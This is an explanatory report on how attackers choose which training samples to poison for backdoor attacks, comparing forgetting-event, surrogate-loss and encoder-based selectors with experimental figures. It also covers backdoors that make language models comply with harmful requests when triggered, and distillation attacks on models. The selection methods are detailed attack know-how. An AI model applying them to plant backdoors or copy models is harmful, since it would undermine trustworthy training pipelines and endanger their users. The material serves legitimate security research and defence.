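# How attackers use learned features to choose training samples, and how training pipelines can defend themselves

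## What does it mean to choose training samples with an encoder?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker inserts or modifies some training samples, the model's owner unknowingly trains on them, and the finished model misbehaves in a way the attacker planned. In model extraction, the attacker sends inputs to a finished model, collects the outputs and trains a copy on them. Either kind of attacker can usually handle only a small number of samples, and some samples help an attack far more than others, so the attacker benefits from choosing them carefully. One method that takes little compute is to run every candidate through an encoder, a trained network that turns an input into a list of numbers. The attacker treats these numbers as coordinates and chooses samples by their position relative to the other candidates.

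In this report, *victim* means either the party that trains on the altered data or answers the attacker's queries, or that party's model. The *candidate pool* is everything the attacker may choose from. The *budget* is the number of samples the attacker may alter or queries it may send. A *selector* is the rule for picking samples from the pool within the budget.

### Poisoning, backdoors and labels

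The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies poisoning attacks by the harm they do. Availability poisoning lowers a model's accuracy overall, so the owner will usually notice a drop in the ordinary performance measures. A backdoor is harder to spot because the model behaves normally until an input contains a *trigger*, a pattern chosen by the attacker, such as a small patch on an image or a phrase in a text. The model then gives the attacker's chosen response. The attacker needs access to the training samples and later to the model's inputs, and according to NIST no other attack in the literature requires both.

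Researchers usually measure a backdoor attack by its *attack success rate*. They add the trigger to inputs that weren't in the training data and calculate the share on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If the model assigns 170 of 200 triggered images to the attacker's target class, the rate is 85%. Researchers also report accuracy on clean inputs, since a backdoor that severely reduced it would be easy to notice.

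Whether the attacker changes the labels affects both how well the attack works and how easily a person can spot it. In a *dirty-label* attack, the attacker adds the trigger to a picture of, for example, a cat and relabels it "aeroplane". Nothing in the picture looks like an aeroplane, so the model can learn that label only from the trigger, but anyone who looks at the picture can see that the label is wrong. In a *clean-label* attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures of aeroplanes and leaves the label alone. A human checker finds nothing wrong with the label, but the model can now learn "aeroplane" from the wings and ignore the trigger. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) give roughly this explanation in *Wicked Oddities* for why clean-label attacks are weaker, and NIST agrees that they typically need more poisoned samples.

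### Features, distances and clusters

An input's *features*, or *embedding*, are the list of numbers that an encoder outputs for it. Real encoders output hundreds or thousands of numbers per image. An encoder is *pretrained* if someone trained it earlier on other data, and *frozen* if nobody trains it further. A pretrained encoder is useful because it tends to give similar features to inputs with similar content, even when they come from a dataset it was not trained on. When Nguyen and colleagues plotted two image datasets in the feature space of a published encoder, the images formed clusters that matched their labels.

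*Cosine distance* measures how far apart two feature vectors point, whatever their lengths: d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). It is 0 for vectors in the same direction and 1 for vectors at right angles. Suppose an encoder gave only two numbers per image, and the pool held four images of one class:

| Image | Features | To A | To B | To C | To D | Mean distance to two nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
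| A | (1, 0) | – | 0.04 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| B | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.04 | – | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| C | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.20 | 0.06 | – | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| D | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.40 | – | 0.56 |

The last column gives each image's nearest-neighbour score, which is its average distance to the k images closest to it (here k is 2). D has by far the highest score because it is unlike the rest of its class. Nguyen and colleagues use the same score with k set to 50 and select the images with the highest values.

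*k-means clustering* divides the pool into k groups, where k is unrelated to the number of neighbours above. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until little changes. With two groups, the toy pool splits into A, B and C in one group and D alone in the other. The centre of the larger group is at about (0.92, 0.29). No image has that vector, so an attacker who wants one image to represent the group takes the nearest, B. k-means usually uses squared straight-line distance, which is exactly twice the cosine distance for vectors scaled to length one, so both methods rank closeness the same way.

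Now suppose the attacker can choose two images. A selector that looks for oddities takes D and C, while one that looks for a representative of each cluster takes D and B. Both choose D because it resembles nothing else in the class, which makes it an oddity and also means that no other image can represent it. B and D give better *coverage*, meaning that the images in the pool lie closer, on average, to the nearest chosen one (a mean squared distance of 0.05, against 0.13 for C and D). The geometry doesn't determine which pair makes the better poison, because that depends on what the attacker is allowed to do with the samples and what it wants to achieve.

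### Three attackers

Suppose a company builds a plant-recognition system with photographs bought from local collectors, one species each. Nguyen and colleagues base their threat model on a malicious collector, here called the *supplier*, which is the most constrained attacker in this literature. The supplier has only the pictures of its own class and does not know the other classes' data, the victim's architecture or the training procedure. It controls which of its pictures carry the trigger, but the labels have to stay correct because it provides only one class. For the supplier, a good sample is one that raises the attack success rate when it carries the trigger.

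The *tamperer* has more access. It takes a released dataset, alters a few samples and lets the victim train on the result. In *Diversity Matters* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the tamperer sees the whole training set with all its classes and may relabel the samples it alters. It doesn't know the victim's architecture, optimiser or starting weights, and it cannot interfere with the training process. A similar attacker targets language models. Developers *fine-tune* these models, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of prompts and answers, and some of that material comes from outside parties. The attacker in *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) adds a handful of poisoned examples to such a set and cannot change the rest.

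The tamperer may seek more kinds of damage than the supplier. It may want a backdoor, which is again measured by attack success rate. It may also want the model to be less accurate or, with a language model, less safe, so that the model complies with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) combined a backdoor with reduced safety. They fine-tuned a Llama model of 8 billion parameters on poisoned examples, and it complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present but mostly refused them otherwise.

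NIST calls poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. The incidents it lists are crude. In one, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, rather than a few carefully chosen samples. Souly and colleagues consider poisoning through the public web practical, but say that the feasibility of poisoning fine-tuning data is less well studied. The supplier and the tamperer are plausible, but the evidence about how they would choose samples comes from experiments.

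The *customer* alters nothing and has the same access as any paying user. It sends inputs to the victim's model, receives answers, which may be bare labels or full sets of probabilities, and trains its own model on the pairs. A model that an attacker trains as a stand-in for the victim's is called a *surrogate model*, and here obtaining the surrogate is the goal of the attack. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 47 papers on copying image classifiers this way, with budgets from under 10,000 queries to over a million. Some of these papers assume the customer has data much like the victim's training set, while others assume it has only unrelated pictures or none at all.

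A query is informative for the customer if its answer improves the copy's accuracy or fidelity. *Accuracy* is the share of test inputs on which the copy gives the right answer, and *fidelity* is the share on which it gives the same answer as the victim. A copy that matches the victim on every test input, including its mistakes, has perfect fidelity but is only as accurate as the victim. An attacker who wants a free product cares about accuracy, while one who wants to practice further attacks on the victim needs fidelity.

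Unlike the chosen-sample poisonings, copying has been reported outside the laboratory. Developers of language models call it distillation, and OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes the standard set-up, in which a "student" model learns from the answers, reasoning or judgments of a "teacher". Distillation is a common and legitimate technique when the developer owns both models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three other laboratories of doing it without permission, through what it counted as more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A copier with that much data has little need to select its queries carefully. However, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new measures cut the harvested data by around 90 to 99%. If that holds up, copiers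 will need to choose their queries more carefully.

### Small budgets

Selection matters most when the attacker poisons few samples, partly because attack success cannot exceed 100%. With enough poisoned samples, random choice gets close to that limit and leaves a selector little to add. Nguyen and colleagues give an example on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. When a patch trigger was added to 5% of the target class (250 images), random choice reached an attack success rate of 31% and choice by encoder reached 90%. At 20% of the class, the rates were 78% and 99%, so the gain fell from 59 percentage points to 21.

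The gain does not always shrink as the budget grows, though. In the same experiments, it rose slightly, from 19 to 24 points, when the trigger was blended over the whole image. On a dataset of traffic signs, the patch trigger barely worked with random choice (about 6% at either budget), and the encoder's advantage appeared mainly at the larger budget. Both results fit the ceiling explanation, since random choice was still far from the ceiling. They also suggest that a budget can be too small for this kind of selection to help much.

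Random choice also depends more on luck when an attack uses fewer samples, since a few ineffective ones average out among 250 but may not among 20. Yang and colleagues poisoned 23 randomly chosen images in a small photographic dataset and repeated the procedure five times. The attack success rate averaged 68%, with a standard deviation of almost 15 points. Some of that spread comes from randomness in training, but none of the six selectors they compared with random choice varied by more than 6 points in the same setting.

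Small budgets are also the ones to worry about. Souly and colleagues trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, though 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. They built the documents partly from random text and placed them at random in the training data, without selecting for effectiveness, so a careful attacker might need fewer than 250. In three backdoor settings, Muhamed and colleagues varied only which poisoned fine-tuning examples they used, keeping the number and everything else fixed, and attack success ranged from 3% to 80%. A defender who tests only randomly chosen poisoned examples could badly underestimate the worst case.

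### Why use someone else's encoder?

An attacker cannot test every possible poison set. Muhamed and colleagues point out that there are about 10²¹ ways to choose 9 samples from 900 candidates, and testing each set means training a model on it. The attacker therefore needs a shortcut, but most shortcuts require something it may not have.

One way to choose samples is to train a surrogate and look for *hard samples*, those the surrogate learns late, forgets often or fits with high loss. Training the surrogate takes computing time and normally requires data from every class, which the supplier lacks. Another way is to use an *influence score*, which estimates how much one training sample changes a chosen outcome of training. Most versions require the victim's gradients or internal activations. The customer could also use a method from active learning, the branch of machine learning that studies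 which unlabelled samples are worth labelling. Its selection rule, the *acquisition function*, often depends on a model that the customer has already partly trained on the victim's outputs.

A public encoder avoids all this. The attacker downloads it, runs the pool through it once and computes distances, without training a model or sending the victim anything that might arouse suspicion. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues needed 21 seconds to choose their samples with an encoder, against 3,542 seconds for a well-known method that trains a surrogate to see which poisoned samples it forgets. A rule that only measures fine detail in each image took 2 seconds, but it produced weaker attacks.

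The encoder is built without information about the victim, so its distances only estimate which samples will be similar or hard for another network trained later on other data. The customer can also use a pretrained network as the starting point for the copy, and Oliynyk and colleagues complain that papers often omit whether this was done. If it was, the quality of the copy may be due as much to pretraining as to the queries.

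### Choosing and altering

Which samples an attacker picks is a separate matter from what it does to them. *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023) divides a poisoning attack into three steps: selection takes clean samples out of the training set, construction turns them into poisoned ones, and poisoning puts them back. Most research on stealthier or stronger backdoors has focused on construction, meaning the design of triggers, but selection can improve without any change to the trigger. The method of Yang and colleagues outputs only a list of positions in the dataset. It produces the list without using the trigger, so an attacker can reuse the same list with a different one. A customer who sends existing pictures unaltered skips construction, and choosing the queries is most of the attack.

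## Why do some poisoned samples count for more than others?

Xia, Li and colleagues (2022) showed in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* that some poisoned samples contribute more to a backdoor attack than others. They poisoned a dataset, trained a surrogate model on it and recorded how the surrogate learned each poisoned sample. A minority of the samples produced most of the attack's effect. Before 2022, attackers nearly always put the trigger on randomly chosen samples, which treated all samples as equally useful.

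### Watching a surrogate learn

Training passes over the dataset many times, and each pass is an *epoch*. A *forgetting event* happens when the model gets a sample right in one epoch and wrong in the next. For a relabelled poisoned sample, "right" means that the model outputs the attacker's target class. If the results over seven epochs are right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong, right, the sample has two forgetting events. A sample that the model learns early and keeps getting right has none.

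Other measures of difficulty are calculated at a single point in training. *Loss* is the quantity that training tries to reduce. For a classifier it is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the sample's label. The *gradient norm* is the length of the gradient of that loss, and it measures how strongly the sample influences the update to the model's weights. *EL2N* is the length of the error vector early in training. The error vector is the model's class probabilities minus the ideal ones, which are 1 for the label and 0 for every other class. Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the label is the first class. The loss is 0.36, the error vector is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and EL2N is 0.37. If the probabilities were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 instead, the loss would be 2.30 and EL2N would be 1.16.

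The forgetting count takes longer to collect because it needs a whole training run, but it seems to carry more information. Li and colleagues compared it with the model's final confidence inside the same selector, on CIFAR-10 with 16 training set-ups. The mean attack success rate was 92.3% with the forgetting count, 91.0% with final confidence and 87.1% with random choice. They also report that Gao and colleagues got the best results from forgetting events when comparing them with loss and gradient norm for clean-label attacks.

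In the original experiment, Xia and colleagues added one poisoned image to CIFAR-10 for every 20 clean ones and trained VGG-16, a standard image network. The network never forgot 66% of the poisoned images, forgot 17% once, and forgot another 17% at least twice. They then removed poisoned images and retrained. Random removal lowered the attack success rate from the start. When they removed the least-forgotten images first, the success rate barely changed until 40% of the poisoned images had been removed. It fell quickly only after about 60%, when they began removing images that the network had forgotten. It declined somewhat between 40% and 60%, so even images that the network never forgets can contribute to the attack. Li and colleagues later tested the opposite order too and found that removing the most-forgotten images first weakened the attack most.

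### The Filtering-and-Updating Strategy

Forgetting events reveal differences between poisoned samples only when the poisoned set is small, because a surrogate trained on more poisoned images learns the trigger faster and stops forgetting. When Xia and colleagues enlarged the set, the number of images with more than one forgetting event stayed about the same. It therefore doesn't work well to poison a great many images, count forgetting events once and keep the most forgotten.

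Their Filtering-and-Updating Strategy (FUS) therefore scores a small set at a time and keeps replacing part of it. With a budget of 500 images on CIFAR-10, it works like this:

1. Pick 500 images at random, add the trigger and change the labels to the target class.
2. Train a surrogate from scratch for 60 epochs on the clean data plus these 500, counting forgetting events for each poisoned image.
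3. Discard the 250 with the fewest forgetting events.
4. Poison 250 fresh images, again picked at random, and add them to the set.
5. Do steps 2 to 4 ten times and use the set that remains.

The published algorithm ends with a refill, so half of the final set has never been scored. Li and colleagues later reduced the share discarded from one round to the next, which leaves only about a tenth of the final set unscored. The mean success rate rose from 91.6% to 92.3%.

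Xia and colleagues tested FUS on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-10, a ten-category subset of the ImageNet photograph collection. They used dirty-label poisoning with a faint trigger image blended over the whole picture. In white-box tests, where the attacker knew the victim's network and training settings, FUS matched the success rate of random selection with 25 to 53% fewer poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and 26 to 32% fewer on ImageNet-10. In black-box tests, where the victim used a different network, optimiser, batch size or learning rate, the reductions were 14 to 59% on CIFAR-10 and 9 to 49% on ImageNet-10.

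In the white-box tests on CIFAR-10, FUS raised the success rate by only 2 to 5 percentage points. These savings sound larger because random choice needs many extra samples to gain even a few points when the success rate is already high. One FUS run trains ten surrogates, so Xia and colleagues matched computing time by comparing the best of three FUS runs with the best of 30 random selections. An attacker who runs the selection once might see a different gap.

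FUS took more images from classes that resemble the target, such as cars when the target was "truck". But random images drawn in the same class proportions did no better than ordinary random choice, so something about the individual images mattered. Li and colleagues also found gains from selecting samples on audio clips and on estimating age from faces, and very small gains (about one point) on news text.

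In *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that FUS often performed about as well as random selection and sometimes worse. They tested it with less than 1% of the data poisoned, and they replaced clean images with their poisoned versions instead of keeping both.

### What the successors changed

FUS++, by Li and colleagues, runs the same loop on a smaller pool of candidates. It trains one surrogate and measures the curvature of the loss around each image, approximated by γ(x) = ‖∇L(x + k) − ∇L(x)‖, where k is the trigger and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image's pixels. A low γ means that adding the trigger hardly changes this gradient. Li and colleagues found that FUS tends to choose low-curvature images, but the 500 lowest did worse than random choice, as did the 500 highest. They blame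 the lack of variety among the extreme images. A random 500 from the lowest 5,000 beat both random choice and FUS. FUS++ therefore uses curvature only to discard poor candidates, then runs the usual filtering on the rest. It needs two rounds to match the mean success rate that their version of FUS reached in 15.

Zhu and colleagues changed the search itself. Their learnable selector (LPS) sets up a contest in which the surrogate tries to reduce its loss while the selector looks for poisoned samples that keep the loss high. After each epoch of surrogate training, the selector scores every image outside the target class by

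score(x) = loss(x with trigger, target class) − loss(x, true class)

and takes the highest scorers, with the same share from each class. Then the surrogate trains for another epoch on the new selection. This considers the whole dataset every time, and 15 rounds cost about 15 epochs, against 600 for the ten rounds of FUS.

Some of LPS's improvement comes from its equal shares and its ban on target-class images, rather than from finding hard samples. When Zhu and colleagues removed both rules, the attack success rate with a patch trigger fell from 80.6% to 71.5%, compared with 68.0% for FUS. The two rules therefore account for nearly three quarters of LPS's lead over FUS in that test, and for between a third and just over half with three other triggers.

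Wu, Han and colleagues introduced representation distance (RD) in *Computation and Data Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (2023), replacing the forgetting count with a single measurement. According to Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency*, the score is the distance between the model's output and the target class, and a greedy search repeatedly keeps the samples with the highest scores. RD is closely related to EL2N, applied to poisoned samples under their false labels. It also saves time, because the distance only needs to be measured early in training. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) adopts RD's short surrogate training for models that process code, and replaces the lowest-scoring candidates each round, much as FUS does.

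In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, He, Xing and colleagues (2023) wanted poisoned samples that are hard to detect. They noticed that randomly chosen poisoned images tend to form their own cluster in the victim's feature space, away from the real members of the target class, so defenders can easily find them. Their selector trains a surrogate on clean data and picks images to which it assigns nearly equal probabilities for the true class and the target class. These images lie close to the boundary between the two classes, so they stand out less after relabelling. However, the backdoor is weaker when the victim uses no defence. With a patch trigger and a victim network matching the surrogate, its success rate was 93.6%, compared with 99.9% for both random choice and FUS.

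Two other selectors use criteria other than forgetting and confidence. High-frequency energy screening (HFE), from *Minimalism is King!* by Xun, Jia and colleagues (2024), ranks images by their fine detail and took two seconds in the timings by Yang and colleagues. Influence-Based Fair Selection (IFS), by Wei, He and colleagues (2025), uses influence scores and adds a fairness requirement.

### Is the trigger a shortcut?

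A common explanation is that the trigger acts as a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with what the label means. Clean-label attacks are weaker because the model can learn "aeroplane" from the wings and ignore the trigger. By the same reasoning, a poisoned sample should be more effective when its ordinary features don't predict its training label, because the model then has to rely on the trigger.

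The two kinds of attack therefore call for opposite choices. In a clean-label attack on "aeroplane", the attacker should want aeroplanes that are hard for the model to recognise. In a dirty-label attack that labels cats as aeroplanes, the attacker should want cats that look very much like cats. A cat that looks a bit like an aeroplane would be poor poison, because the model could learn the false label partly from the cat's shape.

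The evidence from clean-label attacks fits fairly well with the idea that hard-to-recognise pictures help only when their label is true. Li, Sun and colleagues describe a selector called the Outlier Poisoning Strategy, which puts triggers on the samples that are hardest to classify so that the network will depend on the trigger. It was designed for clean-label attacks with two classes, and it does less well with false labels or many classes. FUS++ also gained more over random choice in clean-label attacks (7 to 17 points on CIFAR-10) than in dirty-label ones (1 to 7 points). However, the success rates of clean-label attacks usually start further below 100%, which leaves more room for improvement whatever the mechanism.

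For dirty-label attacks, the best support comes from He and colleagues, who found that choosing boundary images, such as cats that look a bit like aeroplanes, produced weaker backdoors than choosing images at random. They also analysed a simplified case with two round clusters of points and a linear classifier, in which the backdoor grows stronger as the poisoned sample gets closer to the centre of its original class. This holds only up to a point, because if a poisoned sample stays within its original class, its neighbours can outweigh it and leave it with no effect.

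Zhu and colleagues set out to find hard samples, but the images that LPS chose had distinctive, easily remembered patterns, and the model tended to classify the clean versions confidently. This is because the scoring formula subtracts the loss on the clean image, so an image scores well if its loss is low under its true label and high under the false one. A picture that clearly shows a cat, for example, tends to score well. The result contradicts the simple advice to poison hard pictures, but it agrees with the shortcut explanation.

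The findings on forgetting events are harder to reconcile. FUS selects samples that are forgotten often, but Zhu and colleagues compared poisoned sets from different selectors and found that fewer forgetting events were associated with stronger backdoors. Both findings may still hold, because Xia and colleagues compared samples within one set rather than whole sets. A model that has learned the trigger firmly will seldom forget any sample that carries it, so a low count could be an effect of a strong backdoor rather than its cause, though neither paper tests this.

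The shortcut explanation is probably right about why the model comes to rely on the trigger, but it isn't a complete guide to choosing samples. It considers one sample at a time, so it doesn't explain why the 500 lowest-curvature images do worse than a random draw from the lowest 5,000. It also considers only an image's ordinary features, although the right choice depends partly on the trigger. Li and colleagues found that samples selected using one picture as the trigger also worked well in attacks with other triggers, while samples selected using a different picture transferred poorly. They concluded that efficiency comes from the combination of sample and trigger.

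### Slow rehearsals for an unknown victim

FUS and most of its successors simulate the attack, or at least part of the victim's training, before choosing samples. This is slow, because ten rounds of 60 epochs amount to several complete training runs, and the attacker has to repeat them for every new dataset and, to be safe, for every new trigger. FUS++, LPS and RD are considerably faster, but each still has to train a surrogate on the data. Selection also helps less when the attacker has less of the data. When Li and colleagues gave the attacker only a quarter of CIFAR-10 to choose from, the gain of FUS over random choice fell from about 5 points to under 3.

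The other weakness is that the attacker has to guess how the victim will train. Li, Sun and colleagues ran FUS with VGG-16, one optimiser and two routine image alterations, random cropping and mirroring. They then trained victims with different alterations, networks and optimisers, and compared the results with those of an idealised FUS that used the victim's exact settings. The realistic version generally did worse, except where the attacker's and victim's settings were nearly the same. Li, Sun and colleagues attribute the loss to the shortcut nature of backdoor learning, in which a sample's usefulness depends on the training process as well as on the picture and the trigger.

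FUS still beat random choice in every tabulated CIFAR-10 setting, including those where the victim's training differed from the attacker's rehearsal. With the blended trigger, its lead was about 8 points when the victim trained as rehearsed, and between 5 and 10 when the victim used another network or optimiser. In earlier tests by Li and colleagues, the advantage disappeared in two of 16 set-ups on ImageNet-10, both with a high learning rate and a different optimiser from the rehearsal. A mismatch therefore makes the gain smaller and less predictable, and the attacker can't check in advance which case it faces.

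Li, Sun and colleagues responded by replacing the rehearsal with measurements from a pretrained encoder. In their main tests, the encoder was trained on the same dataset as the victim model, but one trained on ImageNet, a general photograph collection, also did clearly better than random selection.

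## Which samples does an attacker choose when the labels must stay correct?

An attacker who must keep the labels correct can put the trigger only on genuine pictures of the target class, and the shortcut explanation suggests picking those that are hardest for a model to recognise. A tamperer who holds the whole dataset can train a surrogate model and see which pictures it classifies poorly. The supplier has only one class, so it has to guess which pictures are hard without knowing which other classes the model will be trained on.

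### Hard images from a surrogate

Gao, Li and colleagues (2023) assumed the better-informed attacker in *Not All Samples Are Born Equal*. This attacker trains a surrogate on clean data from every class, ranks the target-class images by loss, gradient norm or forgetting events, and adds the trigger to the highest-ranked ones. Because the surrogate is trained without the trigger, the attacker needs only one training run, unlike with FUS, and can use the same list with any trigger.

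*A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared the three measures on CIFAR-10 with 500 altered images, a tenth of the target class. With a patch trigger, the attack success rate was 37% for random choice, 53% for both loss and gradient norm, and 72% for forgetting events. With a blended trigger, the rates were 53% for random choice, 58 to 59% for loss and gradient norm, and 71% for forgetting events.

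The ranking is less clear when the attacker can alter much of the class. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. When the attacker put the patch on 100 of them, forgetting events did far better (59%) than gradient norm (25%) or random choice (7%). When the attacker altered half the class, gradient norm was slightly better than forgetting events (82% against 80%), and random choice reached 51%. Two selectors that each take half of a class will probably choose many of the same images, so their results differ less.

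The approach also applies to models that classify graphs, meaning data made of linked nodes, such as molecules. In *Boosting Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the rich ordinary structure of target-class graphs overshadows the trigger, and they pick graphs that a model classifies with low confidence or often forgets.

None of this helps the supplier, which has no data from the other classes. A ready-made classifier is useful only if one of its outputs is the supplier's class. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a model trained on ImageNet can't be used to compute a loss for a traffic sign.

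### The images least like their own class

Nguyen and colleagues therefore measure how unusual each image is. The supplier runs the images in its class through a public encoder and gives each one a nearest-neighbour score, which is its mean cosine distance to the k nearest images of that class, as in the earlier toy example. The supplier then puts the trigger on the images with the highest scores. The main experiments use k = 50.

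Suppose five images have feature vectors of length one that point at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 60 degrees, and k is 2. The two nearest neighbours of the image at 60 degrees are 45 and 50 degrees away. Their cosine distances are 0.293 and 0.357, which average to a score of about 0.325. The other four images each have two neighbours within 10 degrees and score 0.01 or less, so an attacker who can alter only one image would choose the one at 60 degrees.

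Which images count as unusual depends on k. If the class also contained an image at 62 degrees, the score of the one at 60 would drop to about 0.15, because one of its two nearest neighbours would be almost identical to it. With a small k, the selector can therefore miss two unusual images that resemble each other. If k covers the whole class, the score becomes 1 − u · ū, where u is the image's feature vector scaled to length one and ū is the average of all such vectors in the class. The selector then takes the images furthest from the centre of the class.

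The choice of k makes little difference in practice. Nguyen and colleagues altered 500 CIFAR-10 images, using a faint wave pattern as the trigger. The attack succeeded 82% of the time with k = 5 and 79% with k = 1,000, compared with 61% when the images were chosen at random. They recommend a small k, but a difference of two or three points in these experiments may just be noise. The class has only 5,000 images, so k = 5,000 and k = 10,000 should both have covered all of it, yet their success rates were 77.3% and 74.8%.

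The score is only a rough guide to difficulty. For one CIFAR-10 class, its correlation with EL2N, which needs a surrogate trained on every class, was 0.504, so a straight-line fit would account for about a quarter of the variation in EL2N. A moderate correlation is to be expected, because the score contains no information about the other classes. For example, an aeroplane photographed from a strange angle may look unlike other aeroplanes without looking like a ship or a bird.

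Nguyen and colleagues compared poisoned sets in which every image was above the 0th, 30th, 60th or 90th percentile of difficulty for its class. The attack's success rate rose with the difficulty of the set, whether they measured difficulty by EL2N or by their own score.

### Borrowed pictures instead of a borrowed encoder

The supplier can still train a surrogate by filling in the missing classes with unrelated pictures. Researchers call these *out-of-distribution* data because they come from a different source than the victim's data. A supplier of photographs of speed-limit signs might add pictures of fish, churches and garbage trucks, train a classifier on the mixture, and put the trigger on the sign photographs with the highest loss.

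Nguyen and colleagues tried this with pictures from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories. Their *many-class surrogate* keeps the categories of the outside pictures and adds the supplier's class as one more. Their *two-class surrogate* merges all the outside pictures into a single class, so it learns only to separate the supplier's class from them. It uses about as many outside pictures as supplier pictures, since a much larger outside class could dominate the training.

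The table gives attack success rates, in percent, when the supplier altered 5% of the images in its class and the victim trained ResNet-18, a common image network. That 5% was 250 images in CIFAR-10 and 75 in GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. The encoder was *self-supervised*, meaning its developers trained it without labels.

| Dataset | Trigger | Random | Encoder | Two-class surrogate | Many-class surrogate |
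|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 30.8 | 86.2 | 82.3 | 75.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 28.9 | 44.6 | 43.0 | 43.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wave | 50.3 | 76.4 | 72.9 | 65.1 |
| GTSRB | Patch | 5.7 | 10.4 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| GTSRB | Blended | 36.4 | 39.4 | 47.0 | 43.1 |
| GTSRB | Wave | 47.6 | 54.9 | 49.1 | 43.6 |

### Large gains on CIFAR-10

The patch trigger improved most, with its success rate rising from 30.8% to 86.2% (the 90% mentioned earlier came from an encoder trained with labels). Nguyen and colleagues tested 18 combinations of trigger, budget and victim network on CIFAR-10, and choosing samples with the self-supervised encoder beat random choice in all of them, by 4 to 55 points. Accuracy on clean images stayed within about a point of its level under random choice, and the attack also worked against two common defences, STRIP and fine-pruning.

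The encoder did better than the two-class surrogate in 14 of the 18 combinations, even though it needed no training and no extra pictures. So an attacker has little reason to train a surrogate on outside data if a suitable encoder is available.

The clearest evidence that the choice of samples matters comes from a stronger attack, *Narcissus* (Zeng et al., 2023), which optimises the trigger using only the target class and public out-of-distribution data. Nguyen and colleagues used this attack and varied only which 25 CIFAR-10 images carried the trigger. Over three runs, the success rate averaged 56% with random images, 90% with hard ones and 13% with easy ones.

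When the victim trained on Tiny ImageNet in another test, the attack already succeeded 90% of the time with randomly chosen images, so choosing hard images added only 5 points. Choosing easy images reduced the success rate to 2%. An attack that seems to work without selection may still depend on the random draw containing enough hard images.

The supplier doesn't need to have every image of its class. Nguyen and colleagues gave the attacker only a fifth of the CIFAR-10 target class and kept the poisoning rate at 5%. With the wave trigger, the attack succeeded 69% of the time when the attacker chose images with an encoder and 45% when it chose them at random, compared with 76% and 50% when it could choose from the whole class. If the budget was still 250 images, the attacker was altering a quarter of its images and couldn't be very selective, yet it kept most of the advantage over random choice.

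These experiments show that selection helps, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The main results include no measure of spread, and altering more images did not always help. With the two-class surrogate, for example, the patch trigger did slightly worse with 500 altered images than with 250 (80.8% against 82.3%). An earlier workshop version, *Clean-label Backdoor Attacks by Selectively Poisoning with Limited Information from Target Class*, reported a 91% success rate for the wave trigger at a 10% poisoning ratio. In the final paper, the self-supervised encoder reached 81% with that trigger when the attacker altered 10% of the CIFAR-10 class.

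Nguyen and colleagues also compared their encoder-based selector with the loss-based version of Gao and colleagues' method, which they allowed to use all the classes. With 500 altered images, the encoder did better with the patch trigger (92% against 88%) and equally well with the wave trigger (81% each). They also report that it did better with the blended trigger (66% against 58%), but the 66% matches their main result for 1,000 images. Their main result for 500 images is 53%, which is lower than the loss-based method's.

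An encoder trained on only one class therefore selects samples about as well as a surrogate trained on all ten. But the surrogate in this comparison ranked samples by loss, and in the tests by Wu and colleagues, forgetting events beat loss by 12 to 19 points on CIFAR-10. A tamperer with the whole dataset and time to train a surrogate might therefore still do better than a supplier with only one class.

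### Smaller gains on traffic signs

On GTSRB, the encoder again beat random choice in all 18 combinations, but only by 2 to 12 points. With ResNet-18 as the victim, the patch trigger reached only 18% even when the encoder chose a fifth of the class, so selection can't help much when the victim hardly learns the trigger.

Nguyen and colleagues call GTSRB difficult because traffic signs look unlike the ImageNet photographs the encoder trained on, and because the dataset has many classes of unequal size. The difference from ImageNet can't be the whole explanation, because the encoder helped in a test on photographs of public figures, which are also far from ImageNet. In that test, they altered half of one person's 322 training pictures, and using the encoder raised the success rate from 29% to 62%.

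The result also depends on the victim's network. When the victim instead trained a transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of small squares) on GTSRB, choosing 500 images with the encoder raised the blended trigger's success rate from 27% to 55%. That test used a larger budget, but the same kind of encoder and dataset as before.

Results also varied between target classes. With the wave trigger on a tenth of the class's images, the gain was 9 points for a sign with 1,500 images, less than 1 point for one with 900, and 23 points for one with 300. A supplier who tests the method on one class can't assume a similar gain on another.

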